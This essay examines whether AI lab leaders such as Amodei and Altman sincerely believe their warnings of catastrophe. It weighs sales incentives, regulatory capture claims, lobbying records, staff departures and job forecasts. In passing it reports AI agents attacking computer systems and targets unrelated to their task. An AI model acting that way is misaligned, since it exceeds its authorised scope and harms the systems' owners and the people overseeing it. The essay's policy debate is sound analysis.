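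Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how warnings of catastrophe could help AI companies attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which make sense only if their technology is extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and a machine capable of that could presumably do routine office work too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that talk of extinction makes flawed systems look all-powerful and encourages the United States to race China to build them.

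Most of this is about the effect of the warnings, not the motive for them. Serazio says they are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and AI Now describes the benefit to the industry as coincidental. A warning can attract investors even if the person giving it is terrified. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) point out in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* that company bosses could also be trying to fool the public about a danger that happens to be real.

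Warning about AI's dangers is also a strange way to sell it to customers. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent move its money won't be reassured to hear that the agent's maker worries about losing control of it. Most of the biggest technology companies have avoided this pitch. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a murderous AI overlord overhyped, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Mark Zuckerberg evidently expected such warnings to be bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

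But Zuckerberg had a large advertising business to protect. A young AI lab with no profits has more to gain from seeming important and less to lose from regulation, so the same warning could help OpenAI and hurt Facebook.

Many people who give these warnings have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate this. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, stayed in academia and has also warned of extinction. Their agreement answers the argument that AI company leaders must be making up the risk because no well-informed person could believe in it, but it doesn't show that Amodei or Altman is sincere.

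### Would regulation help the companies that ask for it?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to audits and allow outside evaluators to work inside their offices. They would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

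David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called this "regulatory capture", which happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. If obeying the law cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year last quarter. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%.

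Sacks is right about the arithmetic, but it matters only if the law applies to start-ups. A law that covered only companies spending a billion dollars on training would not affect the small custom models he says he is worried about. (It might not stay that narrow, since safety advocates think small models can be dangerous too.)

Other parts of the plan would be odd requests from a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei asking that states be free to go further than the federal rules in most areas, and that careless companies remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed those rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield anyone who follows the federal rules from lawsuits. Public warnings already add to the legal risk, because a company that has predicted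 a disaster will struggle to tell a court that it couldn't have foreseen one.

The warnings also hurt AI leaders politically. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House have come to see these leaders as a political liability.

Still, a rule that slows every lab equally tends to protect whoever is ahead, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Amodei could benefit from his plan and also sincerely think it necessary. Sacks has interests too. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, and investors in start-ups have reason to dislike rules that impose fixed costs. These interests don't refute Sacks's position any more than his charge against Amodei refutes Amodei's.

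### What they said before they had companies

Three of the leaders feared AI before they had AI companies to promote, which suggests that they didn't invent their fears as promotion. In two blog posts in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that he wanted governments to regulate it and inspect what companies could do. He ended the second post by thanking several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario".

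Amodei's early work was about less dramatic dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he was involved in work on AI's risks as early as 2016, and links to a paper from that year. The paper was about accidents, and its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. It is good evidence that he took safety seriously before Anthropic existed, but not that he feared extinction. Altman's thanks are a better clue that he did, since they suggest that the two men were already discussing the worst case.

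Musk was calling superintelligence humanity's greatest existential threat by 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to distribute to researchers working on the problem. He could easily afford the gift, but he had no obvious way to make the money back.

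Altman's posts are less independent of his interests than they look. He already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and within about three months he was proposing an AI project to Musk. In the posts, he called for generous funding for groups that followed safety rules, and hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Such arguments would have helped anyone planning to start a nonprofit lab that promised safe AI to attract donors and researchers. But the usual explanation, that warnings advertise a product by making it sound powerful, doesn't fit 2015, because Altman had no AI product.

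His later statements are harder to interpret. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a long essay on AI the following September, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Later, on the same day as Amodei's plan, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares human goals, might be beyond human control. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

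Altman might have worried less when ChatGPT turned out to be easy to steer, then become alarmed again when AI agents began attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Or he might have warned of the danger in 2015 to recruit people, and offered reassurance in 2023 and 2024 to win customers. The early posts make it likely that he once believed in the danger, but they are poor evidence of what he believes today.

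Selection explains part of the pattern. Someone who thought in 2015 that AI would be powerful and dangerous had more reason to start a lab devoted to safe AI than someone who expected neither. That would make lab founders more worried than the heads of Microsoft or Amazon, even if pay affected no one's opinion. Selection also excludes researchers who thought that no amount of care could make AI safe, because they would have refused to build it. The people who run labs are therefore those who believe that AI is very dangerous and that they can manage the danger.

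### Public calls for rules and private lobbying

OpenAI has twice come close to calling for regulation in public while fighting it in private. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that the United States should have an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, and then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. A month later, Perrigo (2023) published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

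In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the EU's draft AI Act, which imposed strict duties on "high risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high risk by itself, though people could put it to risky uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed AI as high risk if its output could pass as human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left that amendment out. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

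The documents show that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for its own products, but not that Altman disbelieved his warnings, which were about much more powerful systems than GPT-3. A person can sincerely want to require a licence for an AI that might escape human control and still oppose special requirements for one that drafts job advertisements.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with Altman's speeches. This 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, the danger Altman had been describing. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, and said it supported federal regulation instead. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers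 criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* quotes former employees who complained that Altman kept calling for regulation and then opposed it when it was proposed.

A company can honestly prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but saying so commits it to little when Congress isn't about to pass anything. OpenAI's letter is therefore some evidence that Altman's calls for rules were partly for show. However, a leader may believe in a danger and still not want the government to interfere with how he handles it.

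Anthropic's position on the same bill was closer to its public warnings. It asked for changes, and after lawmakers made some, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. Fortune (2024) reported that the amended bill no longer created a new state regulator, and that Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement. The governor vetoed the bill.

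Since then Amodei has asked for stricter rules as his company has grown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his proposal in June for mandatory testing of risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In November he added the waiting period between models. If he had been using fear to raise money while Anthropic was small, we would expect him to have gone quiet once it was large and had more to lose from regulation. But he risks little by asking for a law that may never pass, and 11 weeks after his first essay on slowing down, Congress had not passed one. How Anthropic lobbies over the exact wording of a bill will be better evidence of whether he believes his warnings.

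Sacks proposed a simpler test, which is whether the labs will slow down without waiting for a law, as they would if they really feared what they are building. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the labs to slow down by themselves, without asking for anything in return.

A leader who sincerely believes the warnings might still refuse to stop alone, because doing so may achieve little. If one of four racing labs stops for a year, the other three carry on, so dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same time and the lab that stopped loses its customers and influence. If all four stop, dangerous AI arrives a year later. A sincere leader could therefore refuse to stop alone and still want a rule that stops every lab, including his own. An insincere leader could say the same, knowing that such a rule is unlikely.

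Partial steps are more informative because they require a sacrifice now. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and also pushed back its release schedule. Six weeks matters in a race this close, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic sacrificed. It had recently been renting extra computing power at high prices, so a pause in training might have freed chips for paying customers.

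### People who left

People who leave a company no longer need to repeat its message, and some give up money to speak freely. Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about how it affected Google. A few years earlier he had thought AGI was far off. He changed his mind while Google was paying him, and Google did not want to hear that its technology might be a threat, so his job is unlikely to have produced his alarm. He was criticising the technology more than his employer, which he said had acted responsibly, so outsiders can learn little from his departure about what Google's leaders thought.

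Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. Departing staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares were about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the condition and he kept his shares.

Kokotajlo risked 85% of his savings to stay free to say that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Few people would do that for a story they had made up. Money may have mattered less to him than to most people because he expected AGI soon and feared the result, but that also suggests he believed his forecast. His decision doesn't show that Altman was lying, since Altman could have believed in the same danger and been more confident of handling it.

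Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Unlike the others, he made a direct claim about the sincerity of those who stay, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

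He had no reason to flatter colleagues he was accusing of recklessness, so his word is stronger evidence than a company spokesman's. His claim also fits reports that many employees at both companies think their most powerful models can't be released safely. But he was describing the people who build AI in general, and chief executives have different incentives from researchers. His colleagues might also have picked up their fears from each other. Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days later published an essay calling for slower progress.

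David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint bears on whether OpenAI acts on its warnings. It doesn't settle whether the company's leaders believe them, because a leader can believe that a danger is real and still run a company that handles it badly.

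These departures don't show that the people who remain are indifferent to the risk. Suppose ten employees put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50%, an average of 14.8%. If the two most worried resign, the average among the other eight is 8.5%, though nobody has changed their mind or lied. A later survey of the staff would give a lower figure simply because the most worried employees had left.

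### Warnings about jobs

Amodei has also predicted that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. This warning should be considered separately from warnings that AI might end civilisation, because it is much closer to an advertisement. Few companies want to buy a product that carries that risk, but many would like an AI that does a junior analyst's work, and this is the product's main selling point.

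LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives about job loss, saying they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). He recommended listening to economists instead, many of whom doubt the predicted job losses, and said the warnings were making some high-school students depressed.

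LeCun is right about the incentive, but he doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves the prediction, and the harm to students has no bearing on whether the prediction is true. Early data from the United States fit LeCun's view better. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026, and 77% of the class of 2025 found work within three months of graduating, up from 63.3% a year earlier. These figures count against an immediate collapse, but Amodei's prediction covered several years.

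His policy proposals fit the warning. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested wage insurance and a larger safety net for people whose work AI disrupts. Someone who only wanted to impress employers would have little reason to mention the cost of supporting the workers those employers dismiss. But such proposals also make the prediction sound more serious, at no expense to the company.

Retellings have also exaggerated the claim, which makes Amodei look less careful than he was. In 2025 an article in Fortune said he had predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs, leaving out his qualifier "entry-level". Critics testing his sincerity or accuracy should start from his own words.

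People can check job forecasts and learn from the result, which they can't do with warnings of extinction. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, set a deadline of 18 months for his forecast, so it will be due by the end of 2027. If he then moves the date by another 18 months without explanation, he will look more like Musk than like a careful forecaster who had bad luck.

### People who say there is little to fear

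Reassurance can be as profitable as alarm. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and a slowdown in AI development would reduce its sales. In a 2023 New Yorker profile, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. But in the same profile, he tells an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a rule that someone with no worries wouldn't need. He may have been joking about the microwave or trying to calm an anxious journalist, but critics would soon point out a similar contradiction from the leader of an AI lab.

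Nvidia has accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture too. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes its complaint that he was lobbying against open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia has a stake in that argument because each company that runs its own copy needs chips. Amodei was furious at the suggestion, attributed to Huang among others, that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry, and called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". If Huang believed it, he was mistaken about Amodei's motives rather than lying.

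LeCun's doubts about large language models ran against Meta's interests, but his dismissal of extinction risk suited the company much better. When Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014, hoping to quieten him, he brought LeCun along. LeCun may have dismissed the risk before he joined Facebook, but his new company gives him another reason to do so.

Suleyman sounds both alarmed and reassuring. He told Axios in late 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", but he has also promised that Microsoft will build what he calls humanist superintelligence, which is meant to stay under human control. Microsoft sells AI to offices, so it would benefit if customers believed that AI will soon do most office work and that Microsoft's version is safe, though Suleyman may believe both claims himself.

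Sacks, an AI investor, dismissed the fears as "becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Kokotajlo could show that he was sincere by risking his shares, because he thought his company was doing something dangerous. Someone who sincerely thinks the work is harmless has no reason to resign, so the lack of similar sacrifices by Huang or LeCun shouldn't count as evidence that they are insincere.

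### Building what they call dangerous

LeCun originally asked how anyone could fear AGI and keep working on it. Anthropic's standard answer, quoted in Lawfare, is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that place to others. The company calls this "a calculated bet" and denies that it is a contradiction.

The bet depends on two effects that work against each other:

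**change in risk = danger added by a faster race − danger removed by a careful developer**

Suppose that without Anthropic the other labs would build powerful AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. By joining the race, Anthropic speeds everyone up, which adds three percentage points, but its research and example remove five. The risk falls to 18%, so Amodei would be right to build AI even though he thinks it is dangerous. If they remove only one point, the risk rises to 22%, and he would do more good by staying out.

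So a leader can consistently build AI that they believe is dangerous, and doing so isn't good evidence of insincerity. But nobody can measure either effect to within a few points, and a founder needs one particular answer, which leaves plenty of room for motivated belief. Amodei admits the difficulty, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. For example, he says other companies take more interest in a safety practice after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic drives its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He believes Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, in which case the faster race does more harm than the safety improvements do good.

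Amodei's support for slowing AI development also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But a pause in 2023 could also have kept Anthropic well behind OpenAI, whereas a slowdown in 2026 would help it remain one of the leaders. The evidence had changed by 2026 as well. He cites the growing use of AI to build better AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Either the evidence or the incentive could explain why he changed his mind, and he may not know how much each contributed.

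If Amodei's interests have biased his beliefs, they may well have led him to underestimate the danger, though critics usually suspect him of exaggerating it. A leader can run an AI company without believing that AI could kill everyone, as Nvidia and Amazon show. A leader who does believe it must also believe that care can prevent it, or he would have to close the company. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to take this position to justify what Anthropic does. In 2025 Amodei called some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". He may be right, but those are the arguments he has the strongest motive to reject.

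Someone who lowers Amodei's estimate of the danger because they assume the warnings are hype could therefore be correcting it in the wrong direction. It would be more useful to ask why he thinks the danger is manageable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Outsiders could trust that promise more if the company wrote down in advance which results would make it stop, and let people who don't own its shares judge whether those results had occurred.
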